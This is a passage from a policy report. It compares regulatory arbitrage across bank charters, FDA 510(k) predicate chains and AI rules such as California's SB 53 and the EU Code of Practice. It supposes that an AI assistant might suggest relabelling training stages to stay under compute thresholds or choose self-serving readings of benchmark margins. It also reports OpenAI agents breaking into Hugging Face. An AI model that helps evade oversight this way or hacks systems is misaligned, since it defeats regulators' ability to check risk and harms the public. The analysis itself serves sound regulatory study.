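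This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random. A local recession could cause bank failures and also make state officials reluctant to press struggling banks. Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of state leniency, and shortages of money and staff in state banking departments also contributed. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of working for them later.

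CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, commented on an early version of the study. State regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks. That is a reason to check the data carefully, but an author's employer can't easily explain why ratings rose and fell on a schedule fixed by law. The size of the banks is a bigger limitation. The two groups had average assets of $95 million and $160 million in 1996, and only banks rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, so the results can't establish how a lender as large as Countrywide would respond.

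### Whether competition between regulators helps

Defenders of the American system argue that a regulator that can lose banks to another regulator has a reason to drop pointless rules. They add that state officials know the local economy, and that a choice of supervisors protects banks from an unreasonable supervisor. Banks also have ordinary business reasons to switch. Small banks tend to prefer state charters because the fees are lower and the applications simpler, while banks that want branches in several states tend to prefer national charters. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national charter to a state charter and back within the years Agarwal and colleagues studied.

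The rotation study supports some of this. Charter switches were uncommon among the banks in the sample and unrelated to which examiner was in charge, so healthy banks were not switching in response to tough federal exams. But banks' choices of which state to enter or move to were related to how lenient that state's examiners were. The failures also count against the idea that federal examiners were just needlessly strict. If they had been, a softer examiner should have saved banks money without making them less safe.

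Studies of banks that switched regulators reach different conclusions. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen 2003) examined American banks that changed their main federal regulator and took a mostly favourable view of competition among regulators. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende 2014) found that banks received better ratings after they switched but failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. If the better ratings had reflected sounder banks, the failure rates should have been similar. Both studies rely on banks that chose to move, a problem the rotation avoids, but Rezende's comparison of later failures is a useful check on it.

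Lighter rules also attract business across borders. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found that bank money flowed from countries with stricter bank regulation to countries with lighter regulation. The relationship was stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, so lax regulation alone was not enough to draw large sums. The study shows less about cause than the rotation does, because countries differ in many ways besides bank regulation and the study tracked movements of money, not relocations of banks.

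On balance, the evidence indicates that many banks switch supervisors for reasons other than avoiding supervision. But a bank can fare differently under the same rules depending on who supervises it, and some banks take that into account. The danger that a bank will switch to avoid supervision is greatest when it is in trouble and its current supervisor has noticed.

Congress addressed that situation in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and gave its work to other agencies. The act also barred a bank from converting between a national and a state charter while under a formal enforcement order or memorandum of understanding that concerns a significant supervisory matter. The conversion may still go ahead if the prospective supervisor sends the current one a plan for fixing the problem and the current supervisor doesn't object within 30 days. The new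 supervisor must then make sure the bank carries out the plan.

A healthy bank can still convert for any business reason, so the rule preserves most of the benefits of choice. But it might not have stopped Countrywide from converting, because closer scrutiny of appraisals and unfavourable opinions about a type of loan are not formal orders. A bank that expects an order can also try to convert before the regulator issues it.

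### Where an AI developer is based and where it sells

A frontier AI developer can't switch regulators by converting its charter, as a bank can. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold, as the National Law Review explains, and the definition doesn't depend on where the company is headquartered. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas and kept its customers would therefore gain very little.

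Most developers therefore face several regulators at once instead of choosing one. The history of bank supervision suggests that this overlap matters. Before federal and state examiners began alternating, both generally oversaw a state-chartered bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that after banks moved to alternating examinations, their ratings improved and their capital fell slightly compared with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision hadn't changed. Apparently, the stricter examiner's judgement had prevailed when both were present. If Congress replaced the state AI laws with a single federal law, the effect would depend a good deal on who enforced it, even if the text stayed much the same.

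A developer can still escape a regulator by staying out of its market. In June 2024 Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the European Union and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It released them there the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law. Neither company was avoiding the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, which did not apply until August 2025. The companies' stated reasons call for some caution, since blaming a regulator for a delay can be a form of lobbying.

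Withholding a product is expensive. The invented company in the cost table has a product that brings in $10 million a month. If a quarter of that comes from Europe, staying out for a year costs $30 million. The company would save only the cost of the safety work that Europe alone requires, because it would still have to do much of the same work for California. A short delay to finish an assessment or wait for guidance makes more commercial sense than a permanent withdrawal. The regulator may also want the delay if the company uses the time to test the model.

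### Counting the computing power

Where rules depend on a computing threshold, a developer can plan a training run to end just below it or argue about which operations count toward the total. Banks have no close equivalent to this when they choose a charter.

SB 53 makes the second approach harder, because it counts later training and any other material modifications along with the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out. An invented model shows the effect:

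| Stage of training | Operations in this stage | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Further training for an update | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

No single stage comes near 10^26 operations, but the update takes the model's total over the threshold. An AI assistant told to keep the model outside the law might suggest calling the last stage routine maintenance and arguing that it isn't a "material" modification. It might also suggest treating the updated model as a separate model whose compute count starts from zero. The second argument looks weak, because the updated model would still include all the earlier training. Both suggestions are conjecture, and no public evidence shows a developer using either argument.

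The threshold also matters for frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier of capability. California also counts training after the first stage. The figure apparently includes that training, such as reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on X that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

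If so, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for most of the year's Claude releases, because that duty applies only to frontier models. The statute's other duties apply to the developer, and a company that has trained even one model above the threshold, or started to, remains a frontier developer when it releases smaller ones. Kaplan said "most", so some of the models may be above the threshold, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are among them. Anthropic has treated itself as covered regardless, and published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

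The disclosure does not show that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. Saving money and time gives developers a strong reason to use less computing power for a given result. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to the LessWrong post, he also wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. A company trying to avoid the threshold would more likely stop just below it, because going far below gives up capability for no legal gain.

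Europe's threshold makes avoidance even less plausible, because a model trained with half the compute of California's threshold would still use five times Europe's 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks has complained about a draft federal bill that would set the line at 10^25 and that he attributes to Anthropic. If Sacks is right about who wrote it, Anthropic is asking for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. Better evidence of avoidance would be a planning document that gave the legal threshold as the reason for ending a training run, or a cluster of models just below the line with no technical explanation.

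Whatever the developer's motive, any fixed compute threshold loses coverage as training becomes more efficient. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter on the LessWrong post, illustrates this with guessed figures. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods need only a third of the computing power, a developer could reproduce it with about 10^26 operations, roughly the threshold in SB 53.

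Lawmakers could lower the computing threshold, at the risk of covering many harmless models. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups far from the frontier. Lawmakers could also use a different measure, such as spending. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no computing threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. That would cover an efficient model from a rich company, though the company could dispute which costs count as spending on the model.

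Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use it, along with other measurements, to set limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks what the first stage achieved, even if that stage used little computing power. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so a legal threshold based on loss alone would miss later training that SB 53 now counts.

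California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes. In November the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The EU already has more flexibility, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations.

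### Distilled and borrowed models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can nearly match the teacher's abilities with far less training. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) warns that a developer could train a large teacher, distil it into a student using fewer than 10^26 operations, and release only the student. Curl suggests that the Department of Technology may need to count the computing power used to train the teacher as well.

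The gap is narrower when one company trains both models, because training a teacher above the threshold makes the company a frontier developer, which has its own duties under the law. The company still avoids the transparency report on the student, which is a loss because the student is the model the public uses. If a company instead distils somebody else's model and has never trained one above the threshold itself, SB 53 doesn't apply to it at all on the narrow reading.

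Developers often distil models to make them cheaper and faster to run, so distillation isn't a sign that they are avoiding regulation. The EU AI Act's recitals count synthetic data generation toward a model's computing total, so the computation a teacher model uses to generate training data for a student model should be included. But the recitals don't clearly include the much larger amount of computation used to train the teacher.

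Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, raise the opposite difficulty. SB 53 appears to count the original training of a downloaded model, so a company that adds a little fine-tuning could become a frontier developer. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically be subject to the law. Airbnb might not know this, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computing power it used for training.

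Leaving out the original training would solve Airbnb's problem, but it would also let companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build specialised AI products, fine-tune an open model near the frontier and stay outside the statute. Curl proposes counting all the training but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. This is a sensible compromise, though it replaces a number that a program can check with a phrase that a company's AI adviser can interpret. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, also treats which companies the policy should cover as a question California has yet to settle in carrying out the law.

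### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it, and the business reasons for this are strong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies use unreleased systems to write code, run experiments and help design later models. Some of these systems are "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code or start a training run, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Internal use of powerful models is well documented, but it is so far conjecture that any company has kept a model internal to avoid a regulator.

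California's SB 53 only partly covers AI models that companies use internally. A large developer's safety framework must address internal use, including the risks of models that only employees can access (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Kwon and Casper find that some duties depend on whether the company uses a model "extensively", a word the statute doesn't define. The risk summaries that the state receives omit the underlying test data. If a large developer used a new model internally for six months and then retired it, California would receive about two confidential summaries, and the public would get no report on the model.

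European law is broader in principle. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its research exemption applies only to systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A model that routinely writes production code would have trouble qualifying. Under the Code of Practice, however, the detailed report on a model is not due until the developer places the model on the market. Before then, the main document is the company's general safety framework. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would cover less than either. According to Kwon and Casper, its enforcement provisions apply only once a developer releases a system outside the company.

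In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which tested California's rules on conduct before release. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law can apply to models inside a company, so the obstacle was its definition of a reportable incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, instead of vetoing it.

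A regulator also must know a developer exists before it can ask about internal models. Kwon and Casper note that New York requires the developers it covers to register, while California does not. A company that concludes, with or without an AI adviser, that its training falls below California's threshold doesn't have to tell the state how it reached that conclusion.

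## Choosing what the product is compared with

A company that seeks 510(k) clearance for a medical device proposes which earlier device it should be compared with. That choice affects how much testing the company does and how long the review takes. AI developers make a similar choice when they rely on a safe reference model under the EU Code of Practice. Most of the evidence comes from American device makers, because they have been choosing their own comparisons for 50 years and the Code dates only from July 2025.

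### The three device pathways

Under a law of 28 May 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk, from class I to class III. Many simple devices, such as bandages, need no submission before sale. The others have three main routes to market.

| Pathway | Typical device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one |
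| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with nothing suitable to compare it with | Controls that suit the risk give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk (class III) | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives that assurance for the device itself |

Most devices that need a review take the 510(k) route, more than 3,000 a year (Schmitt 2023, *Expert*). De Novo is for "novel devices of low to moderate risk" (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification* database).

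FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains the 510(k) test. The company files at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device and names a predicate device, the earlier product with which the new one is compared. FDA first checks that the two have the same intended use, then compares their technology. A significant change in materials, design or energy source counts as a difference, but the new device can still pass if the difference does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

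An infusion pump with a longer-lasting battery would probably pass, because reviewers had to ask about battery life for the old pump too. A pump that chose the dose itself probably would not, because reviewers would have to ask whether its medical decisions were sound, which they never had to ask about the old pump.

Once FDA finds a device equivalent, any company can cite it as a predicate for another device. This can create a predicate chain, in which each device reached the market by comparison with the one before. The first device in a chain may have been lawfully on sale before 28 May 1976, when the law took effect, and FDA may never have reviewed it. A company can also cite several predicates, for example when its device combines features from two earlier ones. It can't cite a device that FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. However, most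 recalls are voluntary actions by the manufacturer, which don't disqualify a predicate.

### How small differences add up

Suppose that reviewers could score every device's risk in points, and that they accept or overlook an increase of up to *d* points over the predicate. After *n* steps in a chain,

**largest possible increase = n × d**

Ten steps of one point each allow a total increase of ten points, although no reviewer compares two devices that are more than one point apart. If FDA compared all ten devices with the original one, the total increase would be limited to one point. When the tolerance is a percentage, the increases compound, so ten steps of 10% would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

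The formula gives an upper limit. If each one-point step were as likely to lower the risk as to raise it, the typical change in risk after ten steps would be about three points, and the last device would often be safer than the first. But companies choose their predicates, and a manufacturer that always picks the one requiring the least testing will tend to make the steps go in the same direction.

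The legal test doesn't allow a less safe device, so *d* comes from what the evidence misses. A laboratory test lasting a few weeks can't show how an implant behaves after five years in the body.

A fixed baseline has its own problems. The original device may be half a century old, and a new product that only matched it could be worse than what patients already have. Companies would also have to explain every difference between a modern device and the original, including differences that doctors have understood for decades. A chain of comparisons avoids that work, and each device in the chain can improve on the last.

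### Hip implants and surgical mesh

The best-known predicate chain is that of the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, after registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices. The oldest included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned.

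Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) did the same in *Trials of Transvaginal Mesh Devices for Pelvic Organ Prolapse* for vaginal mesh, which surgeons implanted to support organs that had slipped out of place. They found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately rested on two products, from 1985 and 1996. None of the 61 had clinical trial evidence when FDA cleared it, and randomised trials appeared a median of five years later. The manufacturer of one of the two original products, the ProteGen sling, withdrew it in 1999 because of complications, but devices whose clearance traced back to it stayed on sale. FDA moved mesh for prolapse into class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it.

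The hip fits the drift calculation well, since a reviewer would be very unlikely to accept the ASR XL as equivalent to a hip from the 1960s in a single step. The mesh case has more to do with the first product in the chain. If nobody has tested that product properly, comparisons with it are weak evidence of safety, however small the steps are. Both studies started from a known disaster, though, and researchers could presumably trace an equally long ancestry for many devices that work well.

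### Recalls along the chain

Larger studies avoid part of that problem. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by researchers at Yale, Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco, covers all 156 devices from the 510(k) pathway that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is FDA's most serious category, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had cited a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

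Of the 156 devices, 104 had themselves served as predicates, for a total of 265 later devices. For 50 of the 104, at least one descendant had a Class I recall.

These percentages can't show whether citing a recalled predicate is riskier than citing another one, because every device in the sample had already gone wrong. To test that, the researchers built a matched comparison group. Devices descended from predicates with a Class I recall were 6.40 times as likely as comparison devices to have one later themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). If two in every 100 comparison devices had such a recall, about 13 in every 100 devices with recalled predicates would. The interval is wide, but even at its lower end the risk is more than triple.

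Alexander Everhart and colleagues used a much broader sample of 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% of these, or 4,007 devices, later had a Class I recall or one in the more moderate Class II. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* summarises the main results:

- Devices that cited three or more predicates with an ongoing recall were about 81% more likely to have a recall than devices whose predicates had none.
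- Devices that cited newer predicates had more recalls.
- Devices that cited several predicates had more recalls.

The 81% increase is much smaller than the sixfold difference in the first study, but the two figures measure different things. Everhart's team included less serious recalls and counted a predicate's recall only if it was still under way.

The second result fits the idea that problems take time to emerge. A predicate on the market for only a year may have a flaw nobody has noticed yet. For devices with several predicates, the researchers suggest that an unusual combination of features can cause problems that none of the earlier devices had. For example, a company could cite one predicate for its pump's motor and another for its software, and no earlier product would show how the two work together.

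Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that the two studies did not alarm him. A manufacturer may change a product after clearance, and if that change causes the recall, the version used as a predicate was sound. Some recalls follow unforeseeable circumstances. Many are simple corrections, and Henry would worry only about Class I recalls.

His last point weakens Everhart's results more than those of the first study, which counted only Class I recalls. The objection about timing is stronger. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that about a quarter of the predicates were recalled before FDA cleared the next device. In many other cases, the company could not have known of a recall when it filed. The sixfold figure is therefore weak evidence that companies knowingly pick bad predicates, but better evidence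 that related devices share weaknesses, because a flaw can pass from one design to the next before anyone discovers it.

The association could also have other causes. Some devices, such as ventilators and infusion pumps, do more harm when they fail and so have more serious recalls. A manufacturer with poor quality control may cite its own earlier products, and both devices would then have recalls even if their designs had nothing in common. Matching removes only the differences that the researchers matched on. A more convincing test would compare the reasons for the two recalls. If the pump motor failed in both the predicate and its descendant, the descendant probably inherited the fault. A motor failure followed by a labelling error would suggest a careless manufacturer.

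Avoiding recalled predicates would not prevent most recalls. Schmitt reports that 6.1% of the 4,007 recalled devices, or about 244, had cited a predicate that also had a recall. Even if a ban had prevented all of those recalls, more than 3,700 devices would still have been recalled. Joseph Ross of Yale, who co-wrote the study of Class I recalls, still wants Congress to change the law and told Fierce Biotech that this would improve safety. A ban limited to serious design faults would place little burden on manufacturers, since most clearances don't involve such predicates.

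### Chains of AI-enabled devices

Software's function can change more easily than a hip implant's, which makes the intended-use part of the test harder to apply. *FDA-cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) examined AI devices that FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third traced back to devices with no AI component. In radiology, the AI's task changed frequently along the chain of predicates.

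A hypothetical chain of four programs shows how that could happen. The first program displays lung scans, the second measures a nodule that a radiologist has marked, the third finds nodules itself, and the fourth decides which scans a radiologist should read first. All four help radiologists interpret lung images, and each resembles the one before. But a failure of the fourth program could cause a cancer patient's scan to be read last, a harm that the first program could hardly cause.

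Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI components. This is only partly reassuring, because a tumour missed by both the software and the radiologist may never lead to a report about the software, whereas a patient whose hip implant breaks will go back to the surgeon.

### FDA's advice on choosing a predicate

FDA has tried to influence companies' choice of predicate without changing the legal test. In 2018 it considered publishing the names of devices cleared against old predicates, starting with predicates more than ten years old, in the hope of moving companies towards newer technology. After reading the public comments, it accepted that a predicate's age was a poor guide to its suitability. An old implant may have a long record of safe use, while a recent software device is more likely to have modern cybersecurity features. Everhart's finding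 about newer predicates, published the same year as the draft, supports that change of view.

The draft guidance of September 2023 recommends that a company list every valid predicate and then narrow the list by four practices:

- Prefer a predicate whose maker tested it with well-established methods, such as a current standard that FDA recognises.
- Check that it still performs safely, using FDA's public databases of injuries, deaths and malfunctions.
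- Avoid one with an unresolved safety problem in its design or use.
- Avoid one that has had a design-related recall.

In one example, an infusion pump has many reports of battery failures that seriously injured operators. The reports could point to a fundamental design problem, so FDA recommends choosing another predicate if possible. If there is no other suitable predicate, the company should explain how its own device deals with the fault. FDA also wants the public summary of each clearance to explain briefly how the predicate was chosen. Currently, according to the University of Minnesota, a manufacturer doesn't have to disclose that its predicate has an ongoing recall.

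A company that ignores all four recommendations can still obtain clearance, but BioWorld expected that manufacturers might see the document as "little more than an attempt to limit the devices" they could cite.

The guidance on predicate selection is probably still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the "Under Construction" list, for guidance that FDA intends to develop as resources permit, rather than on either of the two lists of documents for publication that year. The same list included two companion documents, on clinical data and on implants, and guidance on surgical robots, which FDA issued as a draft in September 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency then made completing the surgical robot guidance a priority for fiscal 2027, alongside guidance on AI-enabled devices. Documents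 can therefore move up from the "Under Construction" list, but three years after the draft, predicate selection had not been a high priority.

### AI systems that look for predicates

FDA updates its public database of clearances every month and publishes summaries that name the predicates. An AI system can read those summaries, pick out devices with the same intended use, compare their technology and estimate what tests each comparison would require. Software for following chains of predicates already exists, and researchers studying Class I recalls used a commercial regulatory intelligence platform to find descendants.

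Vendors also encourage companies to treat the choice of predicate as a way to save work. *Understanding Predicate Devices in 510(k) Submissions* (Nofal, 2026), written for the regulatory software company RegDesk, calls predicate selection "a strategic lever" that can streamline testing plans. That is marketing and doesn't show how often manufacturers let AI choose. There is little public evidence on whether AI-proposed predicates are better or worse than those a human specialist would pick.

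The cost formula from the search for routes shows what such a tool might do. In a hypothetical example, an infusion pump would bring in $10 million a month, and its developer could choose between two legally valid predicates.

| Predicate | History | Filing cost | Delay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Cleared in 2011 with older test methods; one design-related recall | $0.2 million | 3 months | $30.2 million |
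| Pump B | Cleared in 2022 with current methods; no recalls | $0.5 million | 5 months | $50.5 million |

A system told to minimise cost would choose pump A and save the company about $20 million. If the company also told it to apply FDA's four practices, it would choose pump B. The search would be almost the same, and software can use the databases of recalls and injuries as readily as the database of clearances.

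AI could make the careful search take much less work than it does now. Henry advises manufacturers to include every device further up the chain that is still on the market in their own safety monitoring. This is tedious for a person when a device has 95 ancestors, but an AI system could do it every night. Whether a company uses AI for a careful search depends mainly on the instructions it gives the system. FDA's proposed summary would help, because a reviewer could see why the company had passed over pump B.

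### Europe's safe reference models

In the EU Code of Practice, a safe reference model plays the part of the predicate, and a similarly safe or safer model plays the part of the new device. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for a reference:

- The developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 qualifies without this.
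- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For anyone else's, it assumes this only if the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it also passes three tests. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". And no known difference, for example in tools or safeguards, should materially increase the risk. The developer applies the tests separately to each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model can be similarly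 safe for one risk but not for another.

Passing the tests changes several duties.

| Duty under the Code | Effect for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Exempt for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Exempt for that risk |
| Report to the AI Office | Still applies, and must justify the comparison |
| Updated report every six months on the developer's most capable models | Exempt if similarly safe for every identified risk |
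| Published summary of the report | Exempt |

Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, uses Anthropic's model family to explain the purpose. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of the work should go into Opus (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). This is sensible because a smaller model trained with the same methods can usually do less, and a second outside evaluation of the same dangers would take scarce evaluators away from a model that needs them more.

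The argument is weaker when the smaller model is newer. Training methods improve, so this year's small model may outperform last year's large one. The benchmark test should detect that. A small model is also cheaper to run, so it may reach many more people, and its safeguards may be easier to defeat. A capability score doesn't measure either of these differences, so the developer has to look for them separately.

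FDA must issue an order before a 510(k) device can go on sale. Under the Code, the developer decides for itself that its model is similarly safe to the reference model, and the AI Office need only have received the report on the reference model. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can release the model with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report doesn't have to include the justification for the comparison, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office learns why no outsider tested it.

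The public may never learn which reference model a developer used. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write these rules into its own policy. METR, which evaluates frontier models, says the draft doesn't represent its recommendations. The draft's summary largely repeats the Code's wording, giving outside evaluators access "unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer". A reader of such a framework would know that the exemption exists, but would need the developer's report to identify the reference model. The Code doesn't require a public summary of that report when a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

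### What counts as a negligible difference

Every benchmark score has some random error. Suppose that two models each answer about 60% of the questions correctly on a test. The standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *N*)

where *N* is the number of questions. With 200 questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9.6 percentage points. With 2,000 it is about three, and with 20,000 about one. Comparing the two models' answers question by question can narrow these margins somewhat.

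A developer could therefore use a short test and present a nine-point rise as statistical noise. That would be a poor reading of the Code, since nine points is hardly negligible. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, so uncertainty should count against the new model, and a short test should make the exemption harder to get. An AI adviser told to find the least burdensome route has a reason to argue instead that the uncertainty supports the exemption.

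Easy tests can also hide large gains in capability. If the reference model already answers 98% of the questions correctly, a far more capable successor can gain at most two points. The Code calls for benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which ought to exclude such tests. But the developer still chooses among the remaining tests and also chooses the reference model. With several of each available, some pairing of test and reference model may produce a pass by luck, for the same reason that the best of many estimates tends to be too high.

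The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. Without that allowance, a trivial gain on one benchmark could trigger an outside evaluation. But the allowance makes the permitted difference, *d* in the drift formula, larger than zero.

### Whether the Code prevents chains

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, releases model B as similarly safe to A, and now wants to compare model C with B. If B can serve as a reference, the EU has created something like a predicate chain, in which small permitted increases in risk can add up. Requiring the developer to compare C with A instead would prevent this.

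There is a case for allowing B as a reference. The Code requires developers to carry out the full assessment before placing any model on the market, with no general exception for similarly safe models. B has been through everything the Code required, so on this view it has completed the full assessment and meets the first condition for a reference.

The case against is stronger. When a reference model loses its status, the Code may require the developer to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. That phrase makes sense only if a similarly safe model has not completed the whole process. The Code's appendix on evaluations also treats external evaluation, which B did not undergo, as part of the full assessment. Since signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate risk,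 the AI Office would have good grounds to insist on a comparison with A.

Campos argues that each specific measure in the Code serves a general commitment to keep risk acceptable, which makes it harder to exploit one measure in isolation. That protection works only if someone enforces the general commitment, and an AI adviser may favour whichever reading suits the company, as some models did in the tax experiments.

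One added sentence could settle the matter by barring a model from being a reference for any risk on which it relied on an exemption. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to promote consistent application. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on that reading in the meantime.

Even under the strict reading, a more capable model D becomes a valid reference if the developer later gives it a full assessment and finds its risks acceptable. This differs from a 510(k) chain because someone has examined D's risks directly instead of inferring them from A's. The full assessment usually includes outside evaluators. But if the developer used the Code's exception for those that can't find suitable evaluators, D could apparently become a reference without outside testing.

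### Old models, several references and open models

Like FDA's treatment of devices from before 1976, the exception for models on the market before July 2025 lets existing products serve as starting points for comparison without going through the new review. The effect should be smaller in AI. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Today's leading models are far more capable, so they can't pass the benchmark test against any of those three. The exception mostly helps developers of smaller models, and it will matter less as old models fall further behind.

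Because the Code treats each risk separately, a developer could use one reference for cyberattacks and a different one for biological weapons. This is close to citing several predicates for one device, which Everhart and colleagues linked to more recalls. A new model might match one reference in hacking skill and another in its ability to work alone for long periods, and the combination could be more dangerous than either reference. The Code also requires developers to judge a model's overall systemic risk, so a careful assessment should reveal this danger, even though neither comparison would.

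The Code uses a separate comparison for security against theft. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. This baseline rises every time a developer releases a better open model, so a model can become exempt without any action by the company that made it. The text doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A model that is worse than an open competitor at most tasks but better at finding software flaws might still be worth stealing, and a developer that relied on its average score would leave it unprotected.

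### When the reference turns out to be unsafe

The Code improves most clearly on the 510(k) system in how it handles problems discovered later. Under 510(k), a device keeps its clearance when its predicate is recalled, and the predicate rules don't require its manufacturer to check for the same fault. Under the Code, if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to address every model that relied on it, either by finding another safe reference model or by doing all the work the developer had skipped.

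The developer of a frontier model may have replaced it by the six-month deadline. In the meantime, the developer must still update its report within a reasonable time if its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and it may not keep the model on the market if the risks are unacceptable.

The option of finding another reference is the weaker part of the rule. Suppose a serious incident shows that model A can evade its safeguards, and the developer had used A as the reference for model B. An AI system could quickly search the developer's other models for one that B also matches on the benchmarks, and finding one would make the paperwork complete again. The developer would still have to rule out other reasonable grounds for concern. Because A and B are closely related, A's fault is such a ground until someone has tested B for it.

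## Deciding whether a change needs a new filing

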